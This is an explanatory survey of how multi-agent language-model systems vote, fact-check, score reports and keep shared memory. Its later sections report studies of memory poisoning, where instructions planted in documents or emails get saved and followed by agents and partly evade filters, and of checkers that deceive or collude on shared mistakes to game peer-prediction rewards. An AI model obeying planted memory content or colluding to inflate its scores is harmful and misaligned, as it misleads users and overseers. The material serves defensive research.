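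These probabilities assume that agents err independently, and that assumption can mislead most when the vote is unanimous. Five independent agents with 80% accuracy would be right 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. But Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the MNLI questions they agreed on unanimously.

A designer can group test questions by vote margin and count how often the majority was right in each group, instead of relying on the formula. Suppose five agents split three to two on 60 of 300 test questions, and the majority was right on 36 of those. The designer would then report a 60% chance that the next three-to-two decision is right, whereas the formula for independent agents with 80% accuracy would give 80%. An estimate from only 60 questions could easily be off by ten percentage points, so a group that often splits three to two needs a larger test.

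## Checking whether a claim is true

A vote gives the odds that a claim is true, based on how often the agents have been right before. Sometimes the group can look up the answer or run a test instead. It makes sense to try that first and vote only on the claims it doesn't settle.

### From a statement to a verdict

Suppose an agent tells its group that a trial published last year gave 200 patients a drug and another 200 a placebo, and that the drug halved the rate of infection. The group first splits this statement into claims that can be true or false separately: the trial was published last year, each arm had 200 patients, the infection rate was half as high with the drug, and the drug caused the difference.

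Each checker then looks for evidence on its own before reading anyone else's report. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) describes three ways agents can come to agree: they may have seen the same evidence, they may have copied one another, or the system may keep overwriting dissenters' entries. Separate searches make copying less likely, although two checkers can still find the same faulty source.

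Next, the group runs a test wherever one exists. A program can find the trial in the journal's index, compare the patient numbers with the paper and work out the infection rates. If 12 of the 200 patients on the drug became infected and 24 of the 200 on the placebo, the rates are 6% and 12%, and the third claim passes. No simple test shows whether the drug caused the difference, because that depends on how the trial assigned its patients and why some dropped out. The panel reviews the evidence and judges this claim, and it may answer "not enough evidence". The record should state which claims passed a test and which were only approved by a panel, since other agents may later rely on them.

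The result also has to reach every agent that holds the wrong answer. Gupta models a record with 16 copies, 14 of them wrong. Agents normally update a copy by reading three earlier reports and adopting the majority's value, so the error tends to persist. If the system pauses these updates and corrects randomly chosen copies from the source, nine checks are enough on average to tip the balance towards the correct value. A 95% chance of lasting recovery takes 23 checks, more than the 16 needed to check each copy once. Where the system allows it, reading the source once and writing the value to all the copies is even better.

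### Extra roles against a plain vote

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more careful procedure improves fact-checking. They used 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, they gave every method the same passages, which mixed evidence for that claim with evidence for other claims.

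In their procedure, called a Tribunal, two roles separately propose quotations for or against the claim. A program checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing who proposed it or for which side. The program keeps a finding only if the auditor and the proposer agree on it, and derives the verdict from the findings it keeps. If it keeps none, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough information". The table shows the results with Qwen 3.5 9B in every role.

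| Method | Right, of 300 | Claims decided | Share of decisions that were right | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Vote over five readings | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |

The Tribunal did worse mainly because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge got right. When it did decide, it was about as reliable as the other methods. Pavlíček and colleagues also tried using the Tribunal's decisions and falling back on the judge's verdict when the Tribunal abstained. This combination got 195 claims right, practically the same as the vote. It corrected 16 of the judge's verdicts and replaced seven correct ones with wrong ones.

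The larger model, Qwen 3.5 27B, answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model, and got only 156 right overall. But when it did decide, it was right 81% of the time. It might still be the better choice for a group in which accepting a false claim is worse than missing a true one.

The program can verify that the passage contains the quoted words, but the auditor still has to judge what they mean. Giving the auditor's role to a larger model or one from another company barely changed how often the Tribunal's decisions were right.

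In a second condition, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence, leaving only passages about other claims. The methods they tested still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may be correct, because a model may have learned the answer in training, but they aren't based on the evidence supplied. Designers can run the same check on their own systems by removing the relevant evidence and counting how many claims still get a verdict.

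### Why agreement is weaker than a passed test

Dividing 91 by 7 gives 13 regardless of what the agents believe. A vote depends on their beliefs, so a panel can unanimously approve a false claim if all its members believe it.

Suppose a test passes 99% of true claims and 2% of false ones, so a true claim is about 50 times as likely to pass as a false one. If a second, equally accurate test fails for unrelated reasons, a true claim is about 2,450 times as likely as a false one to pass both. If 5% of false claims fool every member of a panel, as in the previous section's example, a true claim can be at most 20 times as likely as a false one to win a majority, however many agents the panel has.

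Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often this kind of shared error occurs in panels of independently trained models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All members gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of questions in one mathematics test, 3.0% in a graduate science test and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro. Liu calls this share the "shared-error floor". No threshold can remove these errors, because the panel is already unanimous.

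Agreement was still useful in mathematics. Liu took 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 competition problems and compared ways of choosing one. A panel whose members had each solved the problem separately picked the right answer on 17. The most common answer among the candidates was right on 11, and a single model scoring them was right on 9. Wrong answers to such problems tend to differ, so several models seldom arrive at the same one by accident. When a panel has to be used, having its members solve the problem themselves therefore seems better than having one model grade its own work.

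The results are worse for questions that are hard to check. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling gave no consistent gain over a single answer on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some small open models persuade one another to agree confidently on false claims. The paper recommends testing a model in pairs on claims known to be false before putting it in a group.

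### Paying for reports without an answer key

Without an answer key, a designer can't score checkers by how often they are right. Peer prediction instead scores each report by how well it helps predict other agents' reports. Developers usually use this score to rank or train agents.

Giving two checkers one point each whenever they agree fails because they can score higher by not checking at all. Suppose half the claims are true and two honest checkers are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so each scores an average of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 points per claim. If both always say "true" without reading anything, they agree every time and each scores 1.00.

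The designer can fix this by subtracting how often the two checkers' reports match when each checker reports on a different, unrelated claim.

| Pair of checkers | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement on unrelated claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| One honest, one always says "true" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say "true" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A constant reporter now earns nothing, whoever its partner is.

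The correction matters even more when most claims are true. If 95% of them are, an agent that always says "true" agrees with an honest partner 86% of the time, while two honest checkers agree only 82% of the time. Rewarding agreement alone would then give a checker a reason to stop reading the claims, even if its partner stays honest. With the correction, an honest checker earns about 0.06, and one that always says "true" still earns 0. That difference is small, so the designer would need many claims to tell a careful checker from a lazy one.

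### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extended peer prediction to written answers, which rarely match word for word. One participant's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then with it. The source earns

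$$\log \Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log \Pr(\text{target})$$

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, the source scores log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. If the answer lowers the estimate to 0.3, the source scores about -0.51. An answer that leaves the estimate unchanged scores 0.

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, so they agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can expect to gain by changing its behaviour while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff.

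Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prior unrealistic, since models learn from different data. Their second theorem lets priors differ by a limited amount, as long as they come from the same population. With enough participants and experts, the most an agent can expect to gain by deviating becomes very small. Both theorems concern an agent that deviates alone, so they don't rule out a group that deceives together. Honesty here means reporting what one believes, so an honest agent can still be mistaken.

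Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied correct answers.

Qiu and colleagues also compared peer prediction with an ordinary judge, a model that rates each answer. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge was worse than random guessing at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so its predictions depend heavily on whether the source's answer is honest.

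Peer prediction worked less well with stronger experts. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's peer prediction score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24, so a group with a capable and trustworthy judge may do better to use that judge than peer prediction.

How closely average scores tracked accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. That is discouraging for fact-checking, because many of the claims to be checked are general knowledge.

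A deceptive majority can also win. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher at an even split, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Peer elicitation games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different score for checkers that label answers "correct" or "incorrect". For each pair of checkers, a program counts how often both said "correct" (a), both said "incorrect" (d), and they disagreed in each direction (b and c). It then calculates the determinant, ad − bc.

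For the two honest checkers above, the expected shares are 0.41 for each kind of agreement and 0.09 for each kind of disagreement, so the determinant is 0.41² − 0.09² = 0.16. If one checker always says "correct", two of the four counts are zero, which makes the determinant zero. The program splits each batch of answers in half, calculates a determinant for each half and pays the product of the two. A single answer gives a determinant of zero, so each half needs at least two answers and the batch at least four.

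A checker that always reports the opposite of its judgment earns as much as an honest one, because both determinants become negative and their product is unchanged. Chen and colleagues address this by starting with roughly truthful checkers and keeping each update small.

The experiment used three checkers with about 7 billion parameters each. The game adjusted the probability of each checker's labels without retraining the model. Afterwards, the checkers' majority vote scored 70.7% on MMLU and 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 60.0% and 78.0% for the best alternative method. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote's score rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

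On MMLU, the weakest checker improved from 42.4% to 69.0% and the strongest from 62.7% to 68.2%. All three checkers finished within one percentage point of each other, so part of the gain may come from weaker models moving towards the strongest. That would improve accuracy but leave fewer independent opinions in the final vote.

### When the checkers share a mistake

The proof behind the determinant score assumes that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated once the truth is given. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds because the checkers run separately. Kohli's nine judges also worked separately, yet they were worth only about two independent votes, so the assumption probably doesn't hold.

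Suppose the two checkers in the earlier example are still right 90% of the time but now make exactly the same mistakes. Their answers always match on the same claim and match half the time on different claims, so each earns a reward of 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. If their mistakes were unrelated, each would earn only 0.32, so the scheme rewards equally accurate checkers more when they share errors.

A checker can even earn less by reporting the truth than by repeating the others' mistakes. A third checker that always knows and reports the truth agrees with each of the other two on 90% of claims and earns 0.40. If it also knows which mistake they will make, it can earn 0.50 by repeating that mistake.

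Checkers could also agree on something other than the truth. If half the claims contain a number, and every checker says "true" to exactly those claims, each earns 0.50 without looking at any evidence. Subtracting agreement on unrelated claims doesn't prevent this, because their reports vary from claim to claim.

A designer can expose both problems by mixing in some claims with known answers and scoring the checkers' reports on them against the truth. The checkers must not be able to recognise these claims. Peer prediction can then help compare checkers on the remaining claims, but a high score there still doesn't show that a claim is true.

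### Majorities that contradict themselves

Splitting a statement into parts can cause a different problem, even if every checker reasons correctly. Suppose three agents judge whether a source is genuine, whether it supports a claim, and whether both are true.

| | The source is genuine | The source supports the claim | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
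| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine opinions on logically linked claims. Even when each agent is consistent, a majority can accept each of two claims but reject their combination, a problem called the discursive dilemma. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) traces interest in the dilemma to studies of courts, where three judges can find by majority that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, and still rule for the defendant.

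Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. For linked claims like the three above, no rule meets all the conditions set out in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014). The rule must accept any consistent set of judgments from each agent. Its result must be consistent and must accept or reject every claim (completeness). It must treat all agents alike (anonymity). It must decide every claim in the same way, looking only at which agents accept that claim (systematicity).

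Majority voting is safe for many groups of claims, however. Grandi (2018) proves in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that it never produces a contradiction if every logical link between the claims can be written as rules that each involve at most two claims. "If the quotation is exact, the document exists" is such a rule. Suppose one majority accepted the quotation as exact and another denied that the document exists. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and that agent would have contradicted itself. Three majorities need not share a member, so majority voting can break a rule that links three claims. The cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A in the previous section arises in the same way.

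### Voting on premises or on conclusions

The usual solution is to give up systematicity. Under the premise-based procedure, the agents vote on the first two claims and the program derives the third, so this group accepts that both hold. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the agents vote only on the third claim, and the group rejects it. The group then has no agreed reason for the rejection, because no majority rejects either of the first two claims.

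The choice also affects accuracy, and voting on the conclusion is the more cautious procedure. Suppose three agents each judge each premise correctly 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. When both premises are true, the group accepts the conclusion 80% of the time if it votes on the premises and 70% of the time if it votes on the conclusion. When exactly one premise is true, the group wrongly accepts the conclusion 9% of the time if it votes on the premises and 7% of the time if it votes on the conclusion.

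That caution becomes excessive in long arguments. If a statement has three parts and each agent judges each part correctly 70% of the time, an agent accepts a fully true statement 34% of the time. Nine such agents would accept it 16% of the time if they voted on the whole statement and 73% of the time if they voted on each part separately.

Voting on premises gives agents a reason to misreport, though. Agent 2 thinks the source is genuine but doesn't support the claim. If it cares mainly about the conclusion, it can say that the source is not genuine. The first premise then fails by two votes to one, and the group rejects the conclusion, as agent 2 wanted. Such a manipulation is easy to find with only three claims. Endriss and colleagues show that finding one can be computationally hard when there are many linked claims, but they warn against relying on this difficulty as protection in practice.

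Testing one premise can remove the dilemma. Suppose a digital signature settles whether the source is genuine. If the source is genuine, agent 3 has no remaining objection and joins agent 1 in accepting the conclusion, so the group accepts it by two votes to one under either procedure. If the source is a forgery, all three agents reject the conclusion.

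## Keeping shared knowledge without counting copies as votes

A group that checks many claims usually keeps the results in a shared memory, so agents on later tasks don't have to repeat the searches and tests. Rejected claims belong there too, along with the evidence, in case a later agent needs to reopen the question.

### Storing and deciding

Making a decision means picking one answer, often by a deadline. For example, an engineer who wants to start a pump must treat a valve as either open or closed. A shared knowledge store can instead keep both answers, along with who reported each one and when. Problems begin when a program chooses between the answers by counting entries.

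Suppose a store has ten entries about the valve. Eight list it as open, but agents copied all eight from the same report. The other two list it as closed, each from a separate inspection. The table shows three ways to count these entries. The odds assume that open and closed were equally likely beforehand, that each report or inspection is right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

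| How the program counts | Open | Closed | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 8 | 2 | 4,096 to 1 for open |
| Merging entries with the same wording | 1 | 1 | Even |
| Merging entries with the same origin | 1 | 2 | 4 to 1 for closed |

Counting every entry counts one report eight times. Merging entries that have the same wording removes the copies, but it also merges the results of the two inspections, because both found the valve closed. To count correctly, the program needs provenance, the record of where each entry came from and which entries are copies.

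Provenance doesn't reveal every shared mistake. Both inspectors may have read the same broken gauge. The report and the inspections may also all be correct, if the valve was open on the day of the report and closed by the time of the inspections. Each entry should therefore include when someone observed the valve, which may be long before an agent wrote the entry.

Copies can do harm even if no program counts them. If an agent's search returns the five closest matches, five copies of the report can fill all five places, and the agent will never see an inspection. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a week of detailed activity logs crowds out a one-line instruction about which version of Java to use. Even an agent that sees all ten entries may be swayed by the repetition, just as six unattributed lines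 swayed Hu and Qu's models. Showing each source once avoids both problems.

If the group decides to treat the valve as closed, the store should label that entry as a decision and link it to the two inspections. Otherwise, an agent counting entries later might find three for "closed", although nobody had inspected the valve again.

### Adding an entry step by step

The simplest way to store shared knowledge is to add every new entry and never change an old one. Jayaram and colleagues argue that such a store gets worse with use, because duplicates, outdated advice and contradictions build up and appear in search results. They recommend that a program decide what to do with each new entry before agents can rely on it.

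The program first turns the text into a specific claim, such as "valve 12, position, closed", and notes its source and the time of the observation. It then compares the claim with existing entries about the same valve. The right action depends on the claim's source as well as its content.

| New entry | Action |
|---|---|
| The first entry about the valve's position | Create it |
| Another copy of the same report | Skip it |
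| A second inspection that also found the valve closed | Add the inspection to the existing entry as another source |
| A later inspection that found the valve open | Update the current position and keep the old one as history |
| An inspection from the same hour that found the valve open | Keep both and mark them as conflicting |
| A claim from an unknown website | Quarantine it, so that agents can't use it until someone has checked it |

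*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory, developed at Microsoft, in which a language model compares each new entry with the existing ones. The model then creates an entry if no existing one means the same, updates an entry that covers the topic but is out of date, or does nothing if the store already has the information.

The model compares a public entry with all other public entries, but compares a private entry only with the same user's other private entries. If it compared private entries across users, telling a user that an entry already exists could reveal what someone else had stored.

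Doing nothing is the wrong choice when a matching entry comes from a new source. In the valve example, doing nothing would discard the second inspection and leave the count at 1 to 1. AIM also lets only the user who created an entry change or delete it. This prevents others from overwriting a user's entries, but it also prevents an agent from correcting another user's outdated public entry.

Johnson and colleagues tested AIM on 672 simulated interactions with 93 users. AIM chose the right operation (create, read, update, delete or none) 58.8% of the time under strict scoring, and 70.5% under scoring that accounted for the current state of the store. It correctly labelled 96.0% of memories as private or public. The operation scores cover the whole procedure, so they don't measure how often the comparison step alone merged entries that should have stayed separate.

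### Keeping the losing claim

Voting, debate and judging produce an answer but don't record which claims lost or why. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatticeMind* that a group must therefore settle the same conflict again whenever a similar question comes up. In their design, every entry has a status: proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded.

They also built a version for software projects. Each claim has a key that specifies what it describes, which property, and where it applies, so the database setting for a test system doesn't conflict with the setting for the live one. If a new claim has the same key and value as an existing one, the program adds its source and time to the existing entry. If the values differ, the program compares the evidence, and a change in the code counts for more than a person's note. If the evidence is equally strong, the program prefers the newer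 claim. A language model decides only the cases that remain. The rejected claim stays in the store, marked as contested or superseded.

This rule would keep the valve's second inspection as a separate source. But it could also merge the eight copies into one entry that lists eight sources, so the program still needs a record that all eight come from one report.

Zhou and colleagues tested the main LatticeMind design with the model Qwen3-Max on 75 questions from ConflictBank, a benchmark in which sources contradict one another. They replaced source names such as "authoritative source" with neutral letters, because the names could have revealed the answer. LatticeMind answered 97% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% for a single agent that read all the evidence and 61% for the best method that combined several agents' answers. Removing either its fixed checks or its language-model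 step lowered its accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points.

That is a large advantage, but it comes from a small test of picking the right claim from a few sources. The test doesn't show how well the design would work with hundreds of copies or months of updates. LatticeMind beat a simple merging of the agents' answers on three of four planning benchmarks, but it could not replace deliberation on tasks that reward repeated search.

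### When deduplication hides a contradiction

"The valve is open" and "the valve is closed" differ by only one word. A program that removes duplicates by comparing text may therefore discard the second statement as a copy of the first, even though the two contradict each other.

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in MemClaw, their own commercial memory service. MemClaw compares the text of each new entry with existing ones and rejects close matches before saving anything. It searches for contradictions only after saving an entry, so it never checks the rejected entries for them.

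Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw with 200 pairs of conflicting statements (400 entries). Deduplication rejected 206 entries. Both statements got through in 90 pairs, and in all 90 MemClaw marked the newer statement as replacing the older one.

The 206 rejections probably overstate how often deduplication hides a contradiction. Of the 194 accepted entries, 180 belonged to complete pairs, so only 14 pairs had one statement accepted and the other rejected. In the remaining 96 pairs, MemClaw rejected both statements, which is hard to explain by a conflict between them. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that most of the rejected entries were exact duplicates, partly because their test program varied the wording too little. The order of the checks is still a flaw, but this test doesn't show how common its effects are.

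Margalit and colleagues propose checking for contradictions first whenever an entry has a structured form, such as "valve 12, position, closed". Two entries conflict if they have the same subject and property but different values, however similar their wording. This works only for properties that have one value at a time, such as a valve's position, and not for those that can have several, such as its inspectors. They didn't test the new order of checks.

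The 90 successes show that newer statements replaced older ones, not that the newer ones were true. If an agent copied the old valve report again after the inspections, a rule based on the time of writing would let that copy replace both inspection results. Using the time of observation instead would prevent this.

Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw's provenance records by writing 50 chains of four entries, in which each entry after the first named the one it was based on. They traced every chain back to its start, with the right author at each step, and a typical step took 0.3 seconds. But their test program supplied all the links, and agents may be less careful about recording where they got a claim.

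The test also showed that an agent restricted to one group's entries could fetch another group's entry if it knew the identifier. The operator fixed this the next day, and MemClaw then blocked all 36 attempts in a repeat test.

### Conflicts that disappear before anyone can compare them

A store can compare only the claims that agents write to it. In many systems, worker agents read documents and send summaries to a lead agent, which writes the final report. If a worker leaves a claim out of its summary, the lead may never learn that two documents disagree.

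In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced where such conflicts get lost. They took 11 legal tasks in which agents review a set of documents and report warning signs, and changed numbers in the documents to create 73 contradictions. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each performed every task twice under three arrangements, with similar budgets. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read documents itself and could also use workers. In the third, the lead had to leave all the reading to workers, each with its own share of the documents.

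| Share of contradictions | One agent | Optional workers | Required workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents retrieved both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the agent in charge | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report pointed out the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Required workers retrieved the most conflicting figures but led to the fewest reported conflicts. The largest loss came when they summarised what they had read. They retrieved both conflicting figures in 301 cases but passed both on in only 106. A worker that has read only one of the figures has no obvious reason to think that figure important.

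The lead also missed some conflicts even when it received both figures. It reported 52 of 72 conflicts when one worker had supplied both figures, but only 6 of 35 when the figures came from different workers. The single agent found 24 of the same 72 conflicts (33%) and 10 of the same 35 (29%), so the conflicts split between workers were probably not much harder to find.

When workers were required, detection fell for both GPT models but rose slightly for Claude Haiku 5.5. This arrangement also divided the documents between the workers and kept the lead from reading any, so the experiment can't show which change lowered detection for the GPT models. All three models had the best detection rate with optional workers, which favours letting the lead read the sources and letting workers' assignments overlap.

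A shared store might help if workers saved each important figure with its source before summarising. A program could then match two figures for the same item, even if neither worker had seen both. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing ways of reporting that keep conflicting claims together.

### How one false entry can affect many decisions

Memory poisoning means planting a false or harmful entry in an agent's memory. The attacker usually can't edit the memory directly, so they put the content in something the agent will read during its normal work, such as a document or an email. If the agent saves the content, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more.

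A false entry in shared knowledge can affect every later task in which agents retrieve it, whereas a false vote affects only one decision. Suppose someone plants a false entry and agents then carry out 1,000 tasks. If they retrieve the entry in 40% of those tasks and follow it in a quarter of the tasks where they retrieve it, it will affect 100 tasks.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured both stages with a benchmark called MPBench. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the language model GPT-OSS-120B. On average across several kinds of attack, OpenClaw saved the harmful instruction 34% of the time and HERMES 67%. Once saved, the instruction influenced a later session 17% of the time with OpenClaw and 65% with HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate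 of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Both systems used the same model, so Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' memory designs. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them. Features that help an agent remember useful information can therefore also make its memory easier to poison.

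Filters that look for malicious instructions gave only partial protection. PromptArmor, the best of the four tested, caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable instructions but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary information. Inspecting the text isn't enough, because a false statement about company policy can look exactly like a true one. Dash and colleagues recommend keeping provenance records, quarantining entries from untrusted sources, and setting stricter rules about what agents may save, but they did not test these measures.

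### Differences between memory systems

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems using GPT-5.6 Luna. They planted one harmful instruction during the first task, then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They ran 93 such sequences with each memory system. The results below all use the same basic attack text.

| Memory system | Sequences in which the system stored it | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent followed it | Sequences affected at least once |
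|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, so most of the variation came from later steps. Graphiti, for example, can keep a full record of a session, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, which may leave out the instruction. Mem0 stored the instruction less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts and discards the rest.

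All five systems are vulnerable despite these differences. When Yang and colleagues adapted the planted text to each system, the share of later tasks affected rose for all five, to between 9% and 46%. A memory already full of harmless conversations offered some protection. In longer sequences that began with about 50 such conversations, the planted instruction no longer affected any later tasks with Letta, but still affected some with the other four systems.

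After an agent retrieved the planted instruction, the record of that task could become another entry containing it. In the tests shown in the table, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained the instruction included at least one of these later entries. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. A program that tracked the entries' origins could show that they all came from a single document.

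MPBench and MemoryDojo tested memories that belonged to one agent. In a shared store, a false entry could reach every agent with access, but neither benchmark measured how much further the damage would spread.

### False beliefs that outlast their source

Removing the source of a false claim may not be enough once agents have remembered and repeated it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in groups of six agents. One agent promoted an invented claim, and the other five had no instruction to favour it. All six could exchange messages, keep private memories and search a simulated web. The promoter published articles supporting the claim, and so did any other agent that accepted it.

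Yu and colleagues tested ten models on 540 claims. When asked about the claims directly, with no messages, memories or search results, no model accepted more than 9.1% of them. After ten rounds of interaction, the average share of agents that accepted a claim was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B.

Some of this acceptance was understandable. The claims were about invented things that the original web pages never mentioned, so agents found articles supporting a claim and none against it. A person might also believe several articles about an unfamiliar product. It is less understandable that the four Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims the researchers had classed as impossible.

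In a separate test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues silenced the promoter after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. Acceptance held steady without the promoter because its claim was still in the agents' memories and search results.

The researchers then compared four countermeasures. The reminder and the labels were in place from the start, while the corrections began in round six, after the promoter had stopped.

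| Countermeasure | Agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labels marking the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| A reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| A correction sent to every agent | 27.8% |

The labels probably did little because the official pages contained nothing about the invented subject. Specific corrections worked much better, especially when every agent received one without having to search for it. Even then, more than a quarter of the agents accepted the claim.

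Provenance could help a group send corrections where they are needed. If an engineer discovers that the valve report was wrong, a program can follow its links to the eight copies and mark the report and the copies as withdrawn. It can also notify the agents that read any of these entries and find decisions that relied on them. Marking only the original would leave eight entries that still list the valve as open.

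## Combining different values into one decision

Agents deciding whether a city should spend a spare million pounds on a clinic or on bus routes can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much health matters compared with travel. Checking the facts can't settle that disagreement, so the group needs a way to combine the agents' values.

### Whose values the agents bring

An agent can get its values from several sources. A user may state them in a prompt, or a developer may estimate a public's values from a survey. The agent's instructions may also describe an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce. Without such instructions, an agent relies on the values it acquired in training, which may not match those of any particular person or group. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research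 in which ChatGPT's cultural profile matched no real population.

Most methods for combining values give each set of values a weight. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) suggests taking the weights from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. A weight of 0.40 can mean that the designer thinks a set of values is 40% likely to be right, or that 40% of the people affected hold it. The arithmetic is the same, but fairness matters more in the second case, because a city that always overrules the same 40% of its residents probably treats them unjustly. A designer who acts against values they doubt may wrong nobody.

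### What a vote on values can offer

Polling another 500 agents would show the city more precisely how often such agents prefer the clinic, but there is no known answer for the city to get closer to. A vote can still give each set of values fair influence, or help the group find a compromise that everyone can accept. The city can check for both without knowing which option is morally right.

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can reply that votes on values are also evidence. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor, Jane, who is torn between two moral theories. One implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, the other that she should support local soup kitchens. If the first theory is true, there is a sense in which Jane should pay for the pills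 whatever she believes, and Condorcet's theorem could then apply to her question too.

It is hard to show that a group of agents meets the theorem's conditions. A designer could test the agents on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Good results on those questions would be little evidence of how well the agents judge a clinic against a bus route. Copies of one model may also have learned the same moral mistake. The realist may be right that agreement between agents is evidence for a moral claim, but a designer has no good way to measure how strong that evidence is.

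### The moral parliament

Philosophers call Jane's problem moral uncertainty. The simplest solution is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true, but *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose someone is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests. If utilitarianism comes in ten equally plausible versions, each gets only 9%, so this person has to act as an egoist.

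Newberry and Ord develop an alternative that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. In a moral parliament, each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and the person follows the outcome of the vote. If the ten versions of utilitarianism recommend the same action, their delegates can now outvote the egoists. In a group of AI agents, the delegates could be actual agents, each instructed to argue for one theory.

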